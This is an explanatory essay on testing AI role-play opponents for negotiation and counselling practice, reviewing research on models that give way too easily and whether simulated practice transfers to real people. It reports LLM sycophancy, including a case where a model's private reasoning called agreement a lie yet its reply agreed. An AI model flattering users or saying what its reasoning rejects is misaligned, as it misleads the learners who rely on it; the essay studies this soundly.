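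What the simulated user said seemed to matter more. Tang and colleagues found that the model's position weakened in 44.3 per cent of turns with an emotional appeal, compared with 20.0 per cent for logical fallacies and 21.6 per cent for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering. By contrast, emotional appeals moved models playing Reddit posters less than they moved real people. Neither result shows how Martin will respond to Dana's complaint about her rent, so any test of him should include it.

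Tang and colleagues also read the private reasoning of four models when they collapsed. In 50 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model and topic, the reasoning still contained the correct position, so the model had not lost track of the answer. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning identified agreement as a lie, but its reply agreed anyway.

A tester who can see the model's reasoning can use the same check on Martin. If Martin offers £55,000 while the model's reasoning still includes the 3 per cent limit, the scene hasn't faded, and restating it is unlikely to be enough. If the limit has disappeared from the reasoning, fading is more plausible, although reasoning doesn't always include everything that affects a reply.

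### Why a model might side with the learner

The usual explanation for deference is preference training, in which developers reward the answers that people like, and people seem to like agreement. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes experiments, published in *Science* in 2026, in which Myra Cheng and others found that 11 models endorsed the user's side of personal conflicts 49 per cent more often than people did. More than 2,400 participants then talked to an agreeable AI or a less agreeable one. They trusted the agreeable AI more and were more likely to say they would return to it, but rated the two as equally objective.

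A company that tunes Martin on learners' ratings could therefore soften him without anyone noticing. If preference training is the cause, Martin should be too easy from his first reply, no matter who wrote the scene, and training the model differently should change how easy he is. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) supports this only in part. Retraining five models with a different reward cut sycophancy by 15 to 17 percentage points when the user suggested an answer in advance. It cut giving in to a follow-up challenge, which is closer to what Dana does, by only 0 to 4 points.

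In *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026), three small models played counsellors to clients who argued against changing their behaviour. A good counsellor stays respectful without dropping the subject. The models had already been through preference training, but it had not made them quick to give in. Before any extra training, they dropped the subject in only 3 to 8.5 per cent of their replies and argued or lectured in 24 to 60 per cent.

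The researchers then trained the models on pairs of replies in which the rejected one was confrontational, and the models became less persistent. A judge rated one retrained model better than the original at keeping to the goal only 40 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no change. When one client said that he drank five or six beers over an evening, the original model replied that this could still be binge drinking, and the retrained one said, "That's a good point." Training the models against dropping the subject had no measurable effect, because they rarely dropped it anyway. A plain instruction to respect the client's autonomy made the replies much more respectful without a significant loss of persistence.

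The counsellor may differ from Martin because a counsellor helps the client by keeping the subject of drinking alive, which gives a helpful model a reason to persist, while Martin has to disappoint the person the model is trying to help. The counsellor experiment still suggests that training Martin to be less rude could also make him less firm. Asking for politeness in the scene is a safer first step.

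The character a model plays may also affect how much it defers to the user. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and respond to thousands of opinions followed by questions such as "Don't you agree?" In nine models, the more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. In the largest model, which is still small by current standards, the more agreeable characters agreed less often.

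In those same nine models, the average character agreed less often than the model did without a character. Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.36 as a plain assistant and 0.05 on average in character. Playing a character can make a model less obliging, which is good news for Martin. But each test was a single exchange, and software sorted the answers by keywords, so a low score doesn't show that a character would keep resisting through a meeting.

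### Whether authorship is needed

None of these explanations requires Dana to have written the scene. Zhou's and Seshadri's simulated customers, Rudolph's counselling clients and the parents in Chen's sales conversations were all too accommodating, even though their opponents had not written those roles.

Deference to the user who wrote the scene could still add to the drift, but the experiments cannot measure its effect because they kept the author the same throughout. They also do not rule out a broader deference to whoever speaks as the user, regardless of who wrote the scene. Chat software usually passes the other party's lines to the model as the user's messages, even when the other party is a sales agent.

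The explanations predict different patterns, and more than one may be true.

| Possible cause | When Martin gives way too easily | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The scene fades | Late in a long meeting, even if Dana has not pressed him | Repeating the scene |
| Training rewards agreement | From the first reply, whoever wrote the scene | A different model or different training |
| Martin's temperament | When the scene makes him warm or accommodating | Rewriting his character |
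| Dana wrote the scene | More often than when a trainer wrote the same words | Having someone else write it |

Fading is fairly easy to isolate. The tester has Dana ask for £55,000 after two exchanges in half the conversations and after twenty in the other half, with neutral talk about the team's workload before the request. Her request and arguments stay the same. If Martin gives way more often after twenty exchanges, something about the length has softened him. Real managers might also soften after a friendly half-hour, so the tester should compare Martin's change with theirs.

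### Changing only the author

To measure the effect of authorship, the tester needs two versions of the scene that differ in one sentence. One includes "The learner wrote this scene" and the other "A trainer wrote this scene." Both refer to Dana as "the learner", because the original wording, "I am Dana", would reveal that the learner wrote it.

Both versions must also contain the same facts about Dana. MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that giving a model information about its user can affect how readily it agrees. If Dana's version described her hopes and the trainer's did not, the tester couldn't tell whether a difference in the results came from the author or the extra information.

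The scene should go in the same place in both versions, because models may give more weight to the system prompt, a field for the developer's standing instructions. Many products put a trainer's scene there, while a learner types hers into the chat. A third version, with the trainer's scene in the system prompt, would show what a company gains in practice from changing both the author and the placement.

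Dana's ten messages are written in advance. She repeats her request, mentions her rent and says she feels undervalued, but she never raises the hiring cost or asks what Martin can approve, so any concession is unearned. The outcome is how many messages Dana sends before Martin concedes by offering money, revealing his limit or promising to see the director. The conversation stops there because Dana's next message might no longer make sense. Whoever labels the replies shouldn't know which version produced them.

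Fixed messages make the comparison fair but put less pressure on the model. In Tang's experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed within five turns in 20 per cent of conversations with fixed scripts and in 50 per cent with a user who adapted to its replies. The tester should try the messages out first, because if Martin never gives way to them, the experiment can't detect any effect of authorship. The full experiment could use 20 sets of messages, each run ten times per author.

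Suppose that Martin gives way in 70 per cent of 200 conversations when the learner wrote the scene and in 50 per cent of 200 when the trainer did. The difference is 20 percentage points, and its 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.094,

or about 9 points either way. The true difference probably lies between 11 and 29 points, so authorship matters for this model and scene. (The margin treats the conversations as independent. If some sets of messages work much better than others, the tester should compare the two authors within each set.) A result of 53 against 50 per cent would not show that authorship is harmless, because the margin would still allow a difference of up to 13 points.

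The timing of the concessions would then show whether Martin also weakens. These figures are invented too:

| | Learner wrote the scene | Trainer wrote the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Gave way after messages 1 to 3 | 104 of 200 (52%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Held out, then gave way after messages 4 to 10 | 36 of 96 (37.5%) | 60 of 160 (37.5%) |
| Gave way at any point | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

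Here authorship makes a difference only in the first three messages. After that, a Martin who has held out is equally likely to give way whoever wrote the scene. With the trainer's scene, his chance of conceding is about 7 per cent per message both early and late, so he doesn't weaken over time. Half of those meetings still end in an unearned concession, because Dana has ten chances to get one. The remedy for this Martin is to make him firmer from the start and have someone other than Dana write his part, rather than to remind the model of the scene.

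The tester could also run the experiment with human role-players. An actor who knows that Dana wrote the scene and is paying for the session might go easy on her too. If actors also conceded 20 points more often under the same condition, deference to the author would be a weakness of role-play in general, and replacing the model with a person wouldn't remove it.

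## Testing whether practice carries over to real people

Even if the tester gets Martin to resist as much as real managers do, at the right moments and until the end of the meeting, Dana could practise with him for a week and do no better with her own manager. Researchers call it transfer when practice in simulated encounters improves how people do in real ones. To measure it, they have to test the learners as well as the model.

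Trained actors are a sensible place to start because they are the best opponents a learner is likely to get. If skill with an actor is a poor predictor of skill with real clients, skill with a chatbot is probably a worse one.

### The same clinicians with actors and with clients

Decker, Carroll and colleagues (2012), in *Correspondence of Motivational Interviewing Adherence and Competence Ratings*, compared clinicians' scores in sessions with real clients and with role-played ones. The scores covered adherence (how far a clinician uses motivational interviewing) and competence (how well). Bard (2023), in *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in ‘simulated’ and ‘real-life’ consultations differ*, gives the correlations from that work as 0.05 to 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Bard also cites a 2014 study by Imel and colleagues, in which correlations for adherence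 averaged 0.4 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.75. A correlation of 0.4 means that scores with simulated clients account for about 16 per cent of the variation in scores with real ones.

These figures are low partly because one session is a noisy measure of skill. Imel's team found that a therapist's scores varied much more from one real client to the next than from one simulated client to the next. Suppose that lasting skill accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in scores with actors but only 50 per cent with real clients, and that the rest is luck. Even if skill carried over perfectly, the correlation would be √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.4 is less discouraging when compared with 0.63 rather than 1, but 0.05 is still close to zero.

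Bard's own study followed 36 Swedish vets who advise dairy farmers. Motivational interviewing is useful to them because a farmer often has to change a routine to keep the herd healthy. Half the vets had taken six workshops in the method, and the rest had not yet been trained. Each vet held three telephone consultations with actors playing farmers. The actors had no script, but they began undecided about the change and reacted as they thought the farmer would. The vets also recorded visits to 170 real farms. Professional coders then rated both sets of recordings.

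| | With actors | With farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the client's reasons for change (1 to 5) | 2.63 | 1.58 |
| Treating the client as a partner (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 2.05 |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 2.27 |
| Attempts to collaborate, per 20 minutes | 2.82 | 0.62 |
| Questions, per 20 minutes | 9.84 | 15.46 |
| Simple reflections of what the client said, per 20 minutes | 2.53 | 5.61 |

The vets did some things more often with real farmers, such as repeating back what the farmer had said. But the coders rated their overall approach about a point lower for partnership and for drawing out reasons, even though the vets chose which clients to record and, in long visits, could choose the 20 minutes they thought most relevant.

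Bard offers several explanations. A vet and a farmer who have worked together for years may return to the roles of expert and listener. Each role-play dealt with one problem, but a farm visit might cover several while the vet also attends to animals and paperwork. The vets may also have been more aware of being assessed when they spoke to an actor. And they spoke to the actors by phone but to the farmers in person, so the study can't separate these causes.

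Most of them apply to Dana too. Her simulated Martin talks only about her pay, whereas the real one might start by asking why a client's report is late.

### Right order, wrong level

Scores with actors still gave a fair idea of which vets were better. Bard sorted the vets into four groups by training and skill, once from the role-plays and once from the farm visits, and 31 of the 36 were in the same group both times. That figure overstates the agreement, because the 18 untrained vets formed a single group in both settings. Of the 18 trained vets, 13 stayed in the same group, while about 6 would have done so if the two groupings were unrelated.

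Bard had to use lower thresholds for the farm visits. To count as moderately skilled, a vet needed an average above 3.5 for partnership and empathy with actors, but only above 3 with farmers. The threshold for drawing out reasons fell from 3 to 2.

A simulation can rank people correctly and still score all of them too high. A correlation doesn't detect this because it doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. Suppose five learners score 4.5, 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5 with an actor, and each scores one point less with a real person. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, but if the pass mark is 3, four learners pass with the actor and only two with the real person. A company could safely use the simulated scores to decide which of the five most needs coaching, but the learner who scored 3.5 could not use hers to decide that she is ready, because she would score 2.5 with a real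 person.

If a simulated opponent gives in too easily, the outcomes can fail even to rank negotiators by skill. When Martin agrees to everything, the best and worst negotiators both leave with a promise, so the outcome doesn't show who negotiated better. A rater could still score what each of them said, but a learner who wins with her first sentence never has to use her better arguments.

Bard also checked whether vets' skill with actors predicted how real farmers talked. Farmers whose vets were in the top group with actors voiced 1.55 times as many statements in favour of change as farmers with untrained vets (95 per cent confidence interval 1.12 to 2.10). This is encouraging, but it compares the best of the trained vets with all the untrained ones. Bard also found no detectable difference in the balance between statements for and against change, which may matter more than the number in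 favour.

### Trials of simulated practice

To test whether practice improves people's skills, researchers randomly assign some learners to practise and others to do something else, because recordings of the same people in two settings can't show whether practice improved anyone. Reger, Norr and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual Standardized Patients vs Academic Training for Learning Motivational Interviewing Skills*, had health professionals practise on Mike, an on-screen veteran just back from deployment. Shaikh and colleagues tested their *Rehearsal* system, in which people argue with a simulated customer, colleague or partner.

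Two later trials compared versions of the same training. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) had novice counsellors practise with patients played by GPT-4o. In *ConvoDojo*, Kimani Cross, Santos and colleagues (2026) had managers talk to simulated employees about lateness and a quarrel between co-workers.

| Trial | Learners | Comparison group | Tested on | Measure |
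|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reger and colleagues | 120 health professionals | Studied a written summary for the same time | An actor | Ratings by outside experts |
| Shaikh and colleagues | 40 adults recruited online | Had the same video and notes but no practice | A researcher playing a part by text | Cooperative and hostile moves |
| Louie and colleagues | 94 novice counsellors | Had the same practice without AI feedback | Another AI patient | Skills in each reply, labelled by software |
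| Kimani Cross and colleagues | 145 managers | Had the first practice session without feedback or advice | Another simulated employee | Score from a model judge |

None of these tests involved a real client, employee or manager. The first two at least put learners in front of a person.

Mike follows a branching script and is not a language model. Whenever he pauses, the learner picks one of three replies and reads it aloud. He becomes defensive if the reply lectures him and more open to change if it follows the method. After 45 minutes, learners' scores for partnership and empathy with an actor rose from 3.02 to 3.62 out of 5, while the scores of those who had studied the summary rose from 2.79 to 2.96. The number of reflections per question rose from 0.59 to 0.87 in Mike's group and stayed at 0.53 in the other.

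So people who had only chosen lines from a menu spoke better in their own words afterwards. This fits the idea that a practice opponent's reactions matter more than how lifelike it is. But the program also immediately told learners whether they had chosen well, so the trial can't separate the effect of Mike's reactions from that of this feedback.

The advantage was still there three months later, but both groups had repeated their training just before that test, so the trial doesn't show how long the skill lasts without practice. The readers felt as confident and skilled as the people who had practised with Mike, although they were less skilled.

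*Rehearsal* tested participants by having each of them argue with a researcher who didn't know who had practised. Each side took ten turns. People who had practised used threats or coercion 1.0 times on average, compared with 2.9 times for those who had only watched the video and read the notes. They also appealed to the needs of one or both sides more often, 3.0 times compared with 1.5. The difference between the groups' scores on a quiz about the same strategies could have been due to chance.

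The researcher also followed rules, opening with hostility, answering hostility in kind and yielding to repeated cooperation. These rules came from the same body of theory as the simulator's, so people had practised against an opponent that behaved much like the researcher who tested them. A real colleague might treat the same conciliatory move as weakness. The test also took place straight after training, and it counted what people said rather than whether they settled anything.

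Shaikh's team had tried a plain model that agreed too quickly and a version that hardly changed its position whatever the user said. In the trial, learners practised only with a third version that fell between the two. The results therefore support practice with a responsive opponent over reading alone, but they don't show that the responsiveness made the difference.

Practice doesn't always work better than reading. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* describes an experiment very close to Dana's case, in which people prepared to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off. Three groups had the same amount of time to prepare. One used Trucey, the coaching prototype with a simulated supervisor, another used ordinary ChatGPT, and the third read a handbook with the same negotiation advice as Trucey. Duddu, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Negotiation*, report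 that the handbook did better than both AI tools on empowerment and usability.

They think the chat format was at fault, because it led people through the preparation in a fixed order when they needed to go back and forth. They advise letting learners see the whole problem before planning and then rehearsing. Neither measure shows who would have got the raise, but the result is a good reason to include a reading group in any trial of a simulated manager.

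Results with real patients can also differ greatly from results with actors. In a 2013 *JAMA* trial, Curtis and colleagues randomly assigned trainee doctors and nurse practitioners to practise conversations about serious illness with simulated patients or to receive their usual education. Real patients rated the two groups' communication about equally, and patients of the group that had practised reported slightly more symptoms of depression. The difference in depression symptoms is hard to interpret, because frank talk about dying may upset people even when a doctor does it well. But the similar ratings show that hours of simulated practice may not change anything a patient notices.

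### What learners pick up from the opponent

The study of 94 novice counsellors comes closest to showing how a simulated person's reactions shape what people learn. Each counsellor had a 10-minute text chat with one AI patient, practised for 20 minutes with a second and took a 10-minute test with a third. During practice, half could read AI feedback on their replies.

| Change in share of replies | Practice only | Practice with feedback |
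|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 points | +5.4 points |
| Good reflections | +1.4 points | +3.7 points |
| Good questions | +2.4 points | +6.6 points |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 points | −5.5 points |

Without feedback, the counsellors became less empathetic. The three patients were different characters, which may explain part of the decline but can't explain the 15-point gap between the groups. Both groups cut their poor suggestions by about the same amount, so feedback evidently didn't cause that improvement.

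Louie and colleagues suggest that counsellors who practised without feedback were responding to how the AI patients reacted. The patients were consistently sceptical of suggestions, and these counsellors made fewer bad ones. But the patients reacted much the same whether or not a reply was empathetic, and the counsellors came to show less empathy. The explanation fits both changes, but Louie and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results, and nobody varied the patients' reactions to test it.

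The learners had little chance of noticing the fault. At least 88 of the 94 rated each patient as authentic. In the group without feedback, confidence in skills such as listening and asking open questions rose by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7. Compared with their actual performance, these counsellors had begun by underrating themselves and ended by slightly overrating themselves. (The rise in confidence did not differ significantly between the two groups.)

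If the same thing happens with Martin, Dana will stop doing whatever he ignores and keep doing what he rewards. If he is unmoved by her rent but answers well-chosen and clumsy questions the same way, she would learn to stop complaining about rent, but also to stop asking good questions.

Feedback can make up for some of this, but learners aren't good judges of which feedback works. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) followed 25 psychotherapy students for five weeks. After each session with a simulated patient, software randomly chose one of four ways for the student to review it. Students gave their highest rating, 5.90 out of 7, to comparing particular replies with the AI's alternatives, and gave 4.61 to reflecting on the whole session without AI feedback.

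Yet in the session after the review they liked best, students did no better on the skills the researchers scored, and they asked fewer strong questions. The researchers think the students may have been trying techniques that the software didn't measure. The result could also be chance, since the study compared several skills and several kinds of review.

### Whether an easy opponent helps or harms

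Some trainers would give a beginner a Martin who yields. They reason that a person who dreads asking for money has to get the words out first, and that an opponent who crushes the first attempt may put them off trying again. Once the beginner has gained confidence and fluency, the trainer can introduce harder opponents.

*ConvoDojo* offers the best evidence on whether practice carries over to real people. Nearly 60 per cent of the managers in the study said they would rather do several minutes of dull administrative work than have a difficult conversation with an employee, and 53 per cent would give up money to avoid one. After two short practice conversations with simulated employees, their confidence rose by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and they were willing to do about five fewer minutes of administrative work to avoid a real conversation. Many complained that the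 simulated employees were too agreeable, so the gain in confidence didn't depend on a tough opponent.

The managers' scores for handling the conversation also rose from the first session to the second, but practice may not have caused the rise. The second session used a different scene, and everyone saw advice on screen beforehand, including those who had gone without it the first time. No group skipped the practice. The fair comparison is between the randomly assigned groups. Managers who had received both advice and feedback in the first session scored higher in the second than those who had only practised. This supports teaching alongside the role-play, but it doesn't show how easy the employee should be.

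The opposing worry is that an easy opponent teaches tactics that fail on real people. The managers in *ConvoDojo* became more confident about handling defensive employees in particular, even though many of them found the simulated employees not defensive enough. One called the simulated staff "more reasonable and thoughtful than those I sometimes deal with". That confidence is useful if it persuades a manager to start an overdue conversation, but a manager who expects a real employee to be as calm as the simulated one may not know what to say when the employee gets angry.

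The fall in the counsellors' empathy is the clearest sign that learners adapt to an opponent's faults. Chen's simulated customers warmed to sales pitches far more often than real customers did, so practising on them would also mislead learners. But the counsellors took their test with another AI patient, and nobody trained salespeople on Chen's customers, so neither the harm nor the benefit of practice has been proven with real people.

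The two sides are also talking about different parts of the task. An easy Martin seems reasonable for someone who has never said "£55,000" aloud and needs to hear herself say it. He is a poor guide to which arguments work, because he accepts them all. Kimani Cross and colleagues argue for pushback that is hard enough to make learners use the skill but not so hard that they give up, and suggest letting learners adjust the difficulty. Their advice is sensible, but their experiment didn't vary the difficulty, so it doesn't show which level is best.

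### The missing trial

To settle the question, researchers would have to give two groups the same lessons and change only how readily the opponent yields. They could recruit employees who expect to ask for a raise within six months, give them all the same short handbook, and have them practise with a simulated manager for four 15-minute sessions.

For half of the learners, Martin yields by the third message whatever they say. For the other half, he is calibrated to yield as often as real managers do, both to strong arguments and to weak ones. His job, manner of speaking and the feedback afterwards are the same for both groups. Meetings with the Martin who always yields will be shorter, so learners should start new scenes until the time is up, as Reger's did with Mike. Before the trial, the researchers should try the strong and weak arguments on both versions of Martin to confirm that the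 versions differ as intended.

The test comes a month later, with no practice in between. Each learner meets three actors, who play three different managers and don't know which Martin the learner had. The actors' rules for giving way should come from recordings of real managers, or from people who have turned down such requests themselves. The argument that works best in the test should also be one the learners haven't practised. If the hiring cost sways both the calibrated Martin and the actors, the learners who had that Martin will already have practised the best argument for the test, which is the weakness of the *Rehearsal* experiment.

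After each meeting, the actor rates from 0 to 100 how willing this manager would be to take the request to the director. The learner's score is the average of the three ratings. The actor also guesses which group the learner was in. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, something has revealed the groups to the actor.

The number of learners depends on how small a difference the researchers want to be able to detect. If d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of the scores, the number needed in each group is roughly

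n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a difference of half a standard deviation, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.25, or about 63 learners per group, and a small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data raises this to 64. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, 128 learners in two equal groups would therefore be enough to detect a 10-point difference.

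The trial also needs extra people to allow for dropout. Of Reger's 120 participants, 105 took the test at three months. With similar losses, the trial should start with about 74 people in each group. Detecting a difference half as large would require four times as many. With only 20 in each group, as in *Rehearsal*, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so a null result would be weak evidence that practice has no effect.

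A third group of the same size should spend the practice time reading the handbook. Without this group, researchers could find that practice with the calibrated Martin works better than practice with the yielding one, but not notice that both work worse than reading.

Each learner should also predict their own score just before the test. If practice with the yielding Martin builds confidence but not skill, the learners who practiced with him will overestimate their scores by more than the other group does.

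A test with actors would still miss the main benefit that people claim for an easy opponent, because everyone in it has to ask. Outside the laboratory, a nervous employee can put the conversation off for ever. The researchers should therefore contact everyone again after six months to find out who asked for a raise and who got one. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| | Yielding Martin | Calibrated Martin |
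|---|---|---|
| Asked for a raise | 60% | 45% |
| Got one, of those who asked | 30% | 40% |
| Got one, of everybody in the group | 18% | 18% |

Here, more people ask their manager after practising with the yielding Martin, but the calibrated Martin prepares people better, and the two effects cancel exactly. Comparing only the people who asked would unfairly favour the calibrated Martin, because the extra people who asked after practising with the yielding one may have been more timid or had weaker cases.

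Detecting an increase from 18 to 28 per cent in the share of people who get a raise would take about 275 people in each group, and most researchers can't recruit that many employees who are about to ask for money. A large employer such as Amazon could recruit enough people and randomly vary how readily the simulated employee in its practice system is persuaded. The study could then measure the outcome with a short questionnaire, which the real employee would fill in after the review without knowing which version their manager had practised on.
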